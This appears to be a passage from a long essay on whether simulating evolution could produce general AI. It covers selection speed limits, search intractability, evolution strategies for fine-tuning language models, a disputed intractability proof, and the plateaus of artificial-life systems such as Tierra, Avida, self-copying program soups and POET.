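Avoiding selection for traits unrelated to intelligence is a more promising source of savings. In the formula that animal breeders use, a trait responds to selection in proportion to its correlation with reproductive success. If intelligence had a correlation of 0.01 with reproductive success, equally strong selection for intelligence itself would work a hundred times faster, a saving of two orders of magnitude. Saving five orders would require an average correlation of 0.00001, and nobody has measured the actual correlation over evolutionary time.

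### Speed limits on selection

Selection adds information to a population by removing some variants and keeping others. If half of the offspring survive to breed, selection adds at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, the limit is three bits, because halving 16 three times gives two. The forum post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* uses similar reasoning to argue that a mammalian gene pool gains at most about one bit per generation.

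The physicist David MacKay found that this limit depends on whether organisms reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome has G sites, each either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right ones. The population gains up to about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but can gain on the order of √G bits with recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents.

Suppose a genome has G = 10,000 sites, each with an even chance of starting out right. The average organism then has 5,000 right sites, with a standard deviation of 50. Keeping the better half of a bell curve raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 sites. Without sex, the best organism's descendants soon take over, and further progress must wait for new mutations. Sex keeps producing new combinations, which restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection can gain nearly as much. A sexual population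 could get almost every site right within a few hundred generations, while an asexual one would need thousands.

As Shulman and Bostrom note, this is a simple additive model. Each site contributes separately to fitness, so a good variant stays good whatever it is combined with. The effects of real genes often depend on one another, and recombination can break up combinations that worked. The figure of √G is therefore best read as an upper bound for a very favourable case. The lower limit in the forum post is also uncertain. According to an addendum, a simple simulation of a sexual population did not match the post's result, and in a second programmer's version selection could maintain far more genetic information than the post had claimed.

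The information involved is small compared with the computation. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. Even if selection had chosen every letter since the first neurons, Cotra's total would come to about 2 × 10^31 operations per bit, more than 30,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4. The comparison is somewhat unfair because her total includes every lineage, and nearly all of the worms in it left only worms as descendants, but the computation for those lineages is also part of the waste. Doubling the number of organisms doubles the computation without raising the one-bit limit, though a larger population finds rare mutations sooner.

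A short theorem explains part of what an engineer could improve. According to *information geometry 16*, the square of the rate at which a population gains information equals the variance of its fitness:

(rate of learning)² = variance of fitness.

If half of a population grows at 2 per cent a generation and the other half doesn't grow, the variance is 0.0001 and the rate is 0.01. Doubling the difference in growth doubles the rate. If every variant has the same fitness, the rate is zero. This happens under an all-or-nothing fitness function while every candidate is failing. An engineer can redesign the test so that the candidates' scores differ.

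The engineer can also set the mutation rate. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* reports that on rugged fitness landscapes, those with many separate peaks, selection typically drives the rate to a low value rather than the one that works best in the long run. Most of the harm from a high rate is immediate, while any benefit comes later. Programmers had met the same problem when they let mutation rates evolve in evolutionary algorithms. This worked on toy problems, but on more complex ones the rates generally evolved to poor values.

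### Searches that take too long

Speed limits show how fast selection can go when there is a path of improvements to follow. Without such a path, the time required may grow exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence, multiplying by the same factor each time a fixed number of letters is added. Computer scientists regard such problems as intractable, unlike problems whose time grows polynomially, as a fixed power of the length such as its square.

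In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues calculated how long a population would take to find a DNA sequence with a new function. Any sequence sufficiently similar to a target counted as a success, but less similar sequences had no advantage over one another.

A bacterial gene has about 1,000 letters. If any sequence that matches the target in at least half of them works, there are about 10^538 working sequences, or about 1 in 10^64 of all possible sequences. If every bacterium now alive had tried a new sequence every 20 to 30 minutes for 3.5 billion years, they would have made fewer than 10^45 attempts.

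Starting near the target helps less than one might expect. Any mutation at a matching site moves the sequence away from the target, and only one of the three possible changes at a mismatched site moves it closer. When half of the sites match, a random mutation is three times as likely to move away from the target as towards it. The two probabilities are equal only when three-quarters of the sites are wrong, which is also the average for a random sequence. The expected search time is polynomial if the target area extends beyond that distance and exponential if it stops short, even when the search starts only a few steps outside the area.

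Chatterjee and colleagues also proved that a polynomial number of independent searches does not solve the problem when they start far from the target. Recombination speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence length, which is far too little. Scattering many targets at random may not help enough either.

What they call a regeneration process does help. Suppose gene duplication keeps producing fresh copies of a sequence only two specific mutations from the target. A sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 possible single mutations, so the chance that the next two are the right ones is 2/3,000 × 1/3,000, or 1 in 4.5 million. Most copies mutate away from the target and never reach it, but after a few million attempts one is likely to succeed. The number of attempts needed grows only as the square of the sequence length, and the process works even without selection along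 the way.

Evolution can therefore find something new in reasonable time if it has already solved a similar problem and can keep restarting from that solution. Engineers can do this deliberately by restarting from any saved design. The result shows only that a long search from scratch would have failed without extraordinary luck, not that intelligence was within a few steps of anything that evolved earlier.

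A slope leading to the target is not always enough either. The student project *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) set out to test Artem Kaznatcheev's argument, made earlier that year, that computational complexity limits what evolution can reach. A search that only moves uphill can fail by stopping at a local peak, where no single change improves fitness although better points exist elsewhere. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) describes a less familiar failure, in which the climb to any peak takes exponentially long, even if there is only one peak.

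A landscape of three-bit strings shows how a climb can be so long. The strings 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101 and 100 have scores from 0 to 7, in that order. Each differs from the next by one bit, and only the last is a peak. A program that starts at 000 and always takes the largest improvement reaches 100 in one step. A program that always takes the smallest improvement visits all eight strings. In a 300-bit landscape built the same way, the longest climb would take about 2 × 10^90 steps. That landscape would still have a one-step route, but other landscapes have no such shortcut.

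*When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) investigates which fitness landscapes let local search find the peak quickly. It describes fitness as a sum of contributions from single sites and from groups of interacting sites. If each site has two states and the sites interact only in pairs that form a network with no loops, every uphill search finds the peak quickly. Slightly more complicated networks allow exponentially long climbs. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (2026) identifies another property that affects the speed of a search, the smallest number of sites needed for every interaction to include at least one of them.

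Engineering does not remove the difficulty in general. If two particular classes of problems are different, as most researchers believe, then no efficient method can find a local peak on every landscape. The search is even harder when scores are the only information available. *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* cites a proof that finding a local peak among n-bit strings can then require on the order of 2^(n/2)√n scores, or about 10^46 for 300 bits. Finding the best string can take about 2^(n−1) scores, though the paper calls this bound too pessimistic.

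These results also concern fitness peaks, and human intelligence doesn't have to be one. A population may be exponentially far from the best possible brain and still evolve a brain capable of mathematics, as long as it keeps improving. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that selection succeeds, so anyone who claims that evolution had a smooth path to intelligence needs evidence about that path.

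In his 2009 paper *Evolvability*, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined what selection can reliably reach. He treated an organism's ideal behaviour as a function from circumstances to responses. He called a class of these functions evolvable if a population can get close to any member of it with polynomially many generations, variants and experiences, when selection depends only on how well each variant performs overall.

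Parity is a standard example of a function that fails this test. Suppose a light is on whenever an odd number of switches in some secret subset of 300 are up. A guess that gets the subset wrong by one switch predicts the light correctly exactly half the time, and so does a guess that is wrong about all of them, so you can't tell from the scores which guess is closer. Gradient descent would not help, because the error hardly changes in any direction until the answer is nearly right. But an engineer who understands what kind of problem this is can write down slightly more than 300 settings of the switches, and whether the light was on each time, then find the subset with ordinary linear algebra in under a second on a laptop.

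### Evolution strategies

Engineers who want to evolve a neural network do not have to copy natural selection closely. An evolution strategy keeps one current version of the network and improves it in three steps:

1. Make N copies and add small random changes, called perturbations, to the parameters of each.
2. Score every copy on the task.
3. Average the perturbations, weighted by their scores, and move the original network in that direction.

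As a formula, with θ for the parameters, F for a score, ε for a random perturbation of typical size 1, σ for the factor that scales it and α for the step size, the update is

θ → θ + (α/Nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_Nε_N).

In natural selection, an organism that fails to reproduce passes on no genes. An engineered search that averages the changes made to its copies, weighted by score, also uses the bad copies, because a low score shifts the average away from the change that produced it.

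The error (w − 3)², used earlier to explain gradient descent, shows how the update works. Starting from w = 0, one copy tries w = 0.1 and has an error of 8.41, and another tries w = −0.1 and has an error of 9.61. The difference is −1.2 over a distance of 0.2, which gives a slope of −6. Gradient descent calculates the same slope, but this method finds it without calculus.

Gradient descent and an evolution strategy work equally well with one parameter, but gradient descent is far more efficient with a million. Each pair of scores gives the evolution strategy only one number, the slope along one random direction, and countless combinations of a million slopes could produce that number. Gradient descent finds all the slopes at once by working backwards through the network, which takes roughly three times the computation of running it. An evolution strategy would need about a million perturbations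 to estimate the slopes comparably well.

If every direction matters equally, an update based on N perturbations of d parameters achieves about N/(N + d) of the improvement from a true gradient step. With 100 perturbations and a million parameters, that is about 1 part in 10,000.

The penalty is smaller in practice, largely because directions don't matter equally. Suppose only 1,000 of the million directions noticeably affect the score. Random movement in the others does no harm, so the relevant fraction is 100/1,100, or 9 per cent. The number of parameters therefore matters less than the number of directions that affect the score.

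How well an evolution strategy compares also depends on the method it is compared with. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward, often one number at the end of a long attempt. The gradient method most often used there has to estimate from those rewards which actions were good, so it also has little information to work with. Reinforcement learning varies the actions, while an evolution strategy varies the parameters, and neither gets a slope from the task itself.

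### Measured comparisons

Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI made evolution strategies popular again in 2017 with tests on Atari video games and simulated robots. Their method needed three to ten times as much game data as A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method, to achieve similar results on most of the Atari games. But it didn't have to calculate gradients, and its total computation was about the same. It was also easy to spread over many processors, because they could regenerate one another's perturbations from shared random seeds and only had to exchange scores. With 1,440 processor cores, it trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes.

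Later that year, Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber used a simple genetic algorithm, which keeps the best networks and mutates them without averaging, to evolve Atari-playing networks with more than four million parameters. The algorithm was competitive with standard reinforcement learning methods, so the penalty was clearly far smaller than a factor of four million.

Language models have thousands of times as many parameters, and most researchers assumed that evolution strategies would fail on them. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) reported the first successful use of the method to adjust every parameter in models with billions of parameters, without first reducing the number of dimensions. They conclude that evolution strategies are a viable alternative to reinforcement learning, the usual method for this kind of fine-tuning (further training of an existing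 model for a particular task).

The next obstacle was memory, because a language model's parameters are arranged in large matrices and a separate random matrix for every copy takes a lot of space. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that builds each perturbation by multiplying two much narrower matrices. In the simplest case these are two lists of numbers, and each entry of the large matrix is the product of one number from each list. For a matrix 4,096 entries wide and high, this means storing 8,192 random numbers instead of about 17 million. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) explains that EGGROLL also recreates the random numbers when it needs them, so it does not have to store the perturbations.

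Such simple perturbations cover only a tiny part of the possible changes to a matrix, but many of them can add up to any matrix, so the update is not restricted in the same way. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated how much extra random variation the shortcut adds under a simplified model of the score. The amount shrinks as the matrix gets wider, and at a width of 4,096 it is only 0.098 per cent. They also developed a version that scores one copy for each random direction instead of EGGROLL's two. Given the same running time, it did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 fine-tuning settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, and significantly worse in none.

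That comparison was between two evolution strategies, so it isn't evidence about gradients, but the size of the models is informative. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each word or word fragment. If every update to a 14-billion-parameter model needed 14 billion copies, each processing 1,000 fragments, a thousand updates would take about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is nearly as much as training Grok 4, and university researchers could not have paid for even one such run.

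All the language models in these experiments had already been trained by gradient descent, so they could read, write and do some reasoning before the evolution strategy started. This resembles the regeneration process, in which a search succeeds because it keeps starting from something close to the target. Cotra's starting point for evolution, a randomly connected network of a few dozen neurons, is far from the target, so success at fine-tuning is weak evidence that the same method could build a comparable model from scratch.

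Evolution strategies have a clearer advantage where there are no slopes to calculate, as in spiking neural networks, whose units, like real neurons, either fire or don't.

These comparisons help explain why the savings over natural selection are hard to estimate. If a program could calculate a gradient, showing how each of the three billion letters of a genome affects fitness, one such calculation might replace fitness tests on up to about a billion organisms, saving nine orders of magnitude. That is more than Cotra's estimate requires but far less than the most detailed neuron model would require. But nobody knows how to calculate such a gradient for an animal's whole development and life. In the Atari experiments, where the reward didn't supply a gradient either, gradient-based methods saved hardly any computation.

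### A proof that learning human cognition is intractable

If creating human-like intelligence were intractable in the technical sense, no improvement in search would be enough. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claimed to have proved this intractability for systems that learn from data. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy restates their theorem and argues that the proof fails.

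The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. She has to find a program, within some length limit, that responds to new situations in a human-like way more often than random guessing would. The margin over chance can be very small, as long as it shrinks no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of the situations' size. Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar this low deliberately, reasoning that if even this task is intractable, building a system that really behaves like a person must be at least as hard.

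The proof connects the task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which earlier work had shown to be intractable. The problem starts with example inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer. Either a short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to decide which. A method that could learn human behaviour efficiently would also solve this problem, because one could run it on the examples and check whether the program it produced did better than chance. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, the argument goes, no such method exists.

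Guerzhoy objects that the examples in the two problems are different. Perfect-vs-Chance can draw its examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is more constrained. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, reflects the rules of chess. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on cryptographic puzzles, and such a method would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The theorem therefore shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

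He adds that the same proof would work with "human behaviour" replaced by the photographs in ImageNet, an image collection. It would then imply that learning to classify them is intractable, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Showing that human behaviour contains unlearnable parts might repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms have outputs that are practically impossible to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper to carry out such algorithms, and that learning may become much easier if the examples include the intermediate steps. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method good at some problems and bad at others. Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem leaves open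 whether human behaviour is learnable.

Evolution produced human cognition, but that doesn't refute the theorem. The theorem is about learning from examples of human behaviour, whereas evolution had no such examples and selected organisms by whether they left descendants. One success also can't refute a claim of intractability, which concerns how the required effort grows with problem size and whether a method works reliably. If evolution succeeded through extraordinary luck, the problem could be intractable and observers would still find that they had evolved.

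*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* shows that finding suitable shortcuts for problems that are too hard to solve exactly can itself be intractable, even for a randomised process such as natural selection. Theories that explain how people cope with such problems by saying that evolution gave them efficient shortcuts therefore only move the difficulty to an earlier stage. The paper contrasts them with a theory in which evolution only has to select general-purpose problem-solving abilities and leaves the hard work to the mind. This selection is tractable in the paper's model, though evolving such a mind might still have been impossible for other reasons.

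Children are a better counterexample than evolution. Their brains develop from at most 750 megabytes of genetic information, and nearly all children learn to behave like people after seeing a limited number of examples. This learning works in every generation, however much luck evolution needed to produce it. So a learning method with suitable inductive biases exists and is compact enough to fit in a genome. The example doesn't show how hard it would be for an engineer to find those biases without copying them from a brain.

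## Why artificial evolution stops producing novelty

Extra computing power and faster search methods help only if artificial evolution keeps making progress for as long as it runs, and so far it has not. Evolving programs typically improve for a while and then settle into variations on what they can already do. Life on Earth, by contrast, seems to keep producing new and more complex forms, which researchers call open-ended evolution. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), the introduction to a journal's special issue on the subject, concludes that artificial-life models still cannot do this and that nobody understands the mechanisms well enough to engineer it. Unless that changes, a rerun of evolution could use all of Cotra's 10^41 operations without producing anything as complex as a worm.

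### Programs that copy themselves

Tierra, an early and much-cited system, was a simulated computer whose memory filled with short programs. The ecologist Thomas Ray wrote the first program by hand, and it only copied itself into nearby memory. Mutations made some copies different. Ray set no fitness function, but memory and processor time were limited, so programs that reproduced more successfully became more common. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the programs diversified in ways that included symbiosis and parasitism. The parasites, which Ray had not programmed, reproduced at the expense of other self-copying programs.

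However, Tierra rewarded only reproduction, which doesn't require intelligence and may even favour simplicity. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a related system, Coreworld, in which self-copying programs only two instructions long often took over. When the researchers added a more complex self-copying program of their own, it failed to spread, and copying errors eventually drove it to extinction.

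Programs in Avida, like those in Tierra, copy themselves and descend from a hand-written ancestor, but they also earn extra processor time by performing calculations. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to test how a complex function might evolve. The function, called EQU, compares two strings of bits and reports where they match. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when programs also earned rewards for eight simpler logic functions, but in none of 50 when they earned a reward only for EQU.

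The eight-bit strings showed the same contrast between a fitness function that rewards partial success and one that doesn't. But in Avida the researchers specified only the rewards, and each successful population evolved EQU by a different route. The rewards also limited what could evolve, because a program that already performed all nine rewarded functions earned nothing more for a tenth. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that simulations like Tierra and Avida always tend to get stuck at some level of complexity. They point out that Avida's programs can exploit a "new" food source only if the designers defined it as a possible food source when they set up the simulation.

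### Self-copying programs from random code

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with random strings instead of a hand-written ancestor. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 bytes each and treated every string as a program in an extended version of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, the system joins randomly chosen pairs end to end, runs each pair as a single program for a limited number of steps, then separates the halves and returns them to the soup. Instructions and data occupy the same string, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner.

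Nothing in the set-up rewards copying, but a program that happens to copy itself over its partner becomes two programs, and each can do the same again. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within about 16,000 rounds. They took over within the first 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so only a few of the successful runs can have started with a self-copying program ready to spread. The researchers also found takeovers without random mutation, and concluded that self-copying programs arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

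Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a Google team that partly overlaps with the original one, have since revised this conclusion in *BFF*. The original study could recognise self-copying programs only once they had taken over, and many may have appeared and vanished before that. Even when the researchers added a working self-copying program by hand, it took over within 128 rounds only 22 per cent of the time. The new study used a detector that runs a program next to random strings through five successive copies and checks how much of the program survives. This let the team compare the original system with generating programs at random.

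| Source of new programs | Programs tested per self-copying program found |
|---|---|
| Pairs of programs modifying each other | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

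The soup needed about 53 times as many programs as the last method. The paper's figure is 25, apparently because it compares a number of programs with a number of interactions, each of which tests two programs. The value 64 helps because it can place the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart, which makes an exact copy easier to produce.

Generating whole programs from scratch changes far more bytes than an interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried mutating only 1 per cent of the bytes at a time. With the best mix of bytes, this took about a million programs, still fewer than the soup took. When all byte values were equally likely, it took 440 million. Random mutation therefore needed fewer programs than the soup only because people who understood the language had chosen which bytes to favour.

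In another test, the researchers limited how far programs could assemble copied pieces into larger ones. Self-copying programs still appeared, but they no longer took over. The interactions matter for spreading a successful program, but the experiment gives little evidence that they build one up in stages. The researchers still think biology benefits greatly from recombination, but they no longer consider these interactions an effective model of it.

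How easily self-copying programs arise also depends on the language. In one version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copying programs took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest self-copying program that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. A variant they designed needed only 25 bytes, but neither version produced a self-copying program after billions of executions. This is not surprising unless a great many different 25-byte programs can copy themselves, because any particular string of 25 random bytes turns up about once in 10^60 attempts.

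An engineer can write a self-copying program by hand, so for AGI, the origin of such programs matters less than what happens after they take over. On a simulated Z80, a real computer chip, early self-copying programs copied themselves a little at a time, and later ones replaced them by using instructions that copy whole blocks of memory. In a Forth experiment on one long string, the self-copying programs kept changing but remained broadly similar. The programs became better at copying themselves and competing for space, but no other abilities were reported. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the interpreter, which determines what each instruction does, is fixed throughout.

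These experiments are also tiny. A run of 16,000 rounds executes at most about nine trillion instructions, and Cotra's total is roughly 10^28 times larger. Observing the early Earth at that scale would have revealed nothing that suggested brains would evolve. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a much larger soup would do, though they give no reason to expect it to produce intelligence.

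### Evolving the environment as well

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, blames earlier plateaus on fixed environments that researchers designed by hand. Self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself, always provides an opponent at the program's own level and has produced superhuman Go players. But programs that play virtual football this way will never learn to write poetry or build a flying machine, however long they play. On Earth, by contrast, organisms create new opportunities for one another. Gazelles made it possible for cheetahs to evolve, and cheetahs provide a home for microbes.

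POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which the computer scientist Jeff Clune developed with colleagues, lets the environments evolve too. Each environment is an obstacle course for a simulated robot, described by a few numbers for the hilliness of the ground, the width of the gaps and the height of the tree stumps. The robot on each course has its own neural network. The program works as follows:

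1. It trains a network on an easy course until the network performs well enough.
2. It makes a slightly altered copy of the course and tests the existing networks on it. If the new course is too hard for all of them or too easy for any, the program discards it.
3. It gives the new course a copy of the network that did best there, and continues training on both courses.
4. It periodically tries networks on one another's courses and transfers those that do better.

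POET copies both courses and networks. It selects networks for performance and courses for being difficult but not impossible. Transfers between courses were important because a network that learned a useful skill on one course can replace a network that has stopped improving on another. This allowed POET to solve some courses that direct training could not.

POET's courses all consist of hills, gaps and stumps. The simulator can't produce other obstacles, such as doors or lakes, or other kinds of task, such as chess, so POET must stop producing novelty once its networks can handle every possible terrain. More computing power would only make it reach that point sooner.

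Clune presented POET as an early step towards an "AI-generating algorithm", which would produce general AI while leaving as little as possible for people to design. He proposed three parts:

- a search for the architecture of the neural network, meaning how its units are arranged and connected;
- a search for the learning algorithm, so that the system gets better at learning new tasks;
- a way of generating the environments in which it learns.

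The second part uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, a system learns individual tasks. The outer loop changes that system and keeps the changes that help it learn. Evolution similarly shaped brains that learn during an animal's lifetime, but the outer loop doesn't have to use evolution.

Clune considered generating environments the hardest part and the least studied. He argued that rewarding intelligence directly would not work at the start, because giving bacteria IQ tests would not show which of them were closer to becoming human. A score can also be misleading. For example, someone who set out centuries ago to heat food faster would never have funded research on radar, which led to the microwave oven. He therefore preferred to generate an endless variety of challenges, and expected general AI to emerge eventually as the solution to some of them. He admitted that he didn't know what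 rule to use for choosing which challenges to keep.

Clune also argued that learning everything from scratch is the only approach "that we are certain can work", because evolution has already done it. But he wants to extract evolution's key ingredients and run them with much less computation than evolution used. Since nobody knows what all those ingredients are, evolution's success doesn't guarantee that a reduced version would work.

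Making the environments less restricted can make useful ones harder to find. Clune suggested using neural networks that could in principle generate any environment. In an early test, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster from data generated by another network of this kind than from real examples. But that test had a known target. Without one, a generator that can produce anything mostly produces useless environments, and Clune acknowledged that the search might become intractable.

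### A definition that allows plateaus to be measured

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to state exactly what a plateau is a failure of. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of things, such as designs, programs or skills, and tries to predict what comes later. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

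- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In other words, the sequence always has something harder to predict further ahead, but seeing more of it always improves the predictions. A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns its statistics and then has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary, unrelated channels, it fails the learnability condition, because earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

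Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. A sequence of new aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them, or for an alien who already knows all about aircraft. DeepMind's AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept acquiring new skills for about a month of training before the novelty started to level off. Hughes and colleagues conclude that with ten times as much computation, AdA would almost certainly no longer count as open-ended. To keep acquiring new skills, it would need a richer world and a larger network.

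They count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended, though only within Go, because it kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and that the experts could learn from. They say large language models trained on a fixed dataset are not open-ended for anyone able to model that data, although this argument is weaker for models that continue to train on the results of their own actions.

Even a randomly drifting number is open-ended for ever by this definition. Suppose a number goes up or down by 1 with each toss of a coin, and the observer measures error as the square of the difference between prediction and result. After 100 tosses, the best prediction for any later toss is the current value. The expected error is 100 for toss 200 and 200 for toss 300, so the sequence is novel. By toss 150, the expected error for toss 200 has fallen to 50, so the sequence is also learnable. Hughes and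 colleagues rely on the observer's measure of error to capture what is interesting, so whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on that choice. The test can show that a system has stopped producing novelty, but not that the system is getting closer to intelligence.

*Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) distinguishes three kinds of open-endedness, which this definition does not. Exploratory open-endedness means finding new forms within an existing space of possibilities, while the expansive and transformational kinds enlarge or change that space. The paper finds that the many topics it draws from theoretical biology are relevant only to the exploratory kind. The plateaus of Avida and POET seem to occur because these systems have only exploratory open-endedness and their spaces are small.

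### Uses that no one can list

Roli and colleagues argue that no program can leave its space of possibilities. Their argument starts from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to an agent with goals. An engine block, for example, can serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. No one can list all its uses or deduce one from another. Someone who knows that an engine block can hold down paper can't infer from this that it has a corner sharp enough to crack a coconut.

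Roli and colleagues argue that a program needs a precisely defined set of objects, properties and operations, which they call its ontology. It can combine these in a vast number of ways, like LEGO bricks, but it can't do the equivalent of cutting a brick in half or taping two together unless its designers provided for that. Organisms, they argue, can find new uses for things because they build and maintain themselves, which makes some things good or bad for them and gives them goals of their own. They conclude that true AGI is impossible on machines that only run algorithms, and that open-ended evolution is impossible in a computer simulation.

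The argument is weakest where it infers that no program can find the uses because no one can list them in advance. A physics simulation doesn't need a list of uses. If it represents the shape, weight and hardness of an engine block, dropping the block on a simulated coconut cracks the coconut, even if no programmer thought of that use. An evolving population in that simulation could come to depend on it.

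Roli and colleagues would say that the use isn't truly new because it was implicit in the simulation from the start. But in that sense, every use of a real engine block was implicit in the laws of physics, and no crow or person has ever discovered anything new. If Roli and colleagues count real discoveries as new, they need another reason to exclude the simulated ones. One possible reason is that the physics of living things can't be computed even approximately, but their examples don't show that.

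Roli and colleagues discuss a robot that has an engine block and must open a coconut. By bumping into things, it could learn that the block is hard and sharp, but not that this matters for the task, and it would get no sign of progress until the nut broke. Success would be "blind luck over some unknown time scale". This describes search without partial rewards well, as in the Avida runs that rewarded only EQU. It doesn't distinguish computers from nature, though, because mutations are blind too. Roli and colleagues reply that even bacteria have a basic form of agency, which mutations alone lack. They then have to show that agency can't be computed, and for this they rely partly on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no formal model captures everything an organism could do. They accept that people can always extend a model to include a behaviour it has missed. A system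 could therefore fail to capture everything an organism could do and still match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is what AGI means here.

They also consider the objection that an algorithm that imitates agency well enough might be indistinguishable from a real agent. They answer that their account explains living things better. That may be true, but a perfect imitation would still satisfy a definition of AGI based on performance. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) restates the case against artificial agents. The notes to a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), show that he still considers the ability to judge which problems are relevant a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

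Roli and colleagues claim that an algorithm's actions don't emerge from the history of its internal organisation. A comment in the forum thread *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* says this is just an obscure way of describing memory, which language models have in their trained parameters. That answers the literal wording, but Roli and colleagues mean a body that continually rebuilds the conditions for its own existence, which a file of parameters doesn't do. The real disagreement is whether intelligence requires such a body.

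Mathematical models also suggest that evolution in a formal system need not get stuck. *Emergence of complex data from simple local rules in a network game* (2020) describes work in metabiology, which treats organisms as programs and mutations as changes to them. One model reaches N bits of algorithmic complexity (roughly, information that no shorter program could generate) after a number of mutations that grows only slightly faster than N², so complexity can increase without limit in such a model. But the best-known version assumes an oracle that can tell which programs will eventually stop, which no ordinary computer can do in general, and complexity in this sense is not intelligence.

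If life did depend on something uncomputable, engineers might still be able to use it. Chalmers made this point in reply to Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued that people can do things no ordinary computer can. Chalmers wrote that if people are natural systems, the processes responsible must exist in nature, and there is no obvious reason why an artificial system could not include them. Roli and colleagues accept something similar when they mention robots built from living cells. Even if their argument is correct, it rules out AGI only on conventional computers.

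The critics' case against existing simulations is stronger. The programs in Avida and the robots in POET can exploit only what the designers put into their worlds, and those worlds have very few properties. A world with enough physical detail for unplanned uses to keep appearing would take far more computation to simulate, which was Sempere's concern about the evolution anchor. The obstacle is then the amount of computation, and no one knows how much detail would be enough.

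### Complexity and the "relevantly similar" process

Plotnitsky objected that evolution may be too complex to reproduce, which could hold even if evolution is computable. Chalmers answered that a "relevantly similar" process would be enough, meaning one that also produces an intelligent system.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible because no one can perfectly model the complex system of the human brain. The philosopher William Rapaport replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that their argument shows only that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. The same reply works against Plotnitsky if the question is whether AGI is possible at all. It is less useful against doubts that AGI will come "before long", since a practical impossibility can last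 for centuries.

Chalmers is right that an exact copy of natural evolution is unnecessary. Avida evolved a complex function without cells or chemistry, and populations reached it by different routes. But by his definition, no one can tell whether a simulation is relevantly similar to natural evolution until it has succeeded. Tierra, Avida and POET all have copying, variation and selection, as natural evolution does, and each stopped far below intelligence. Those three features are therefore not enough at the scales tried so far.

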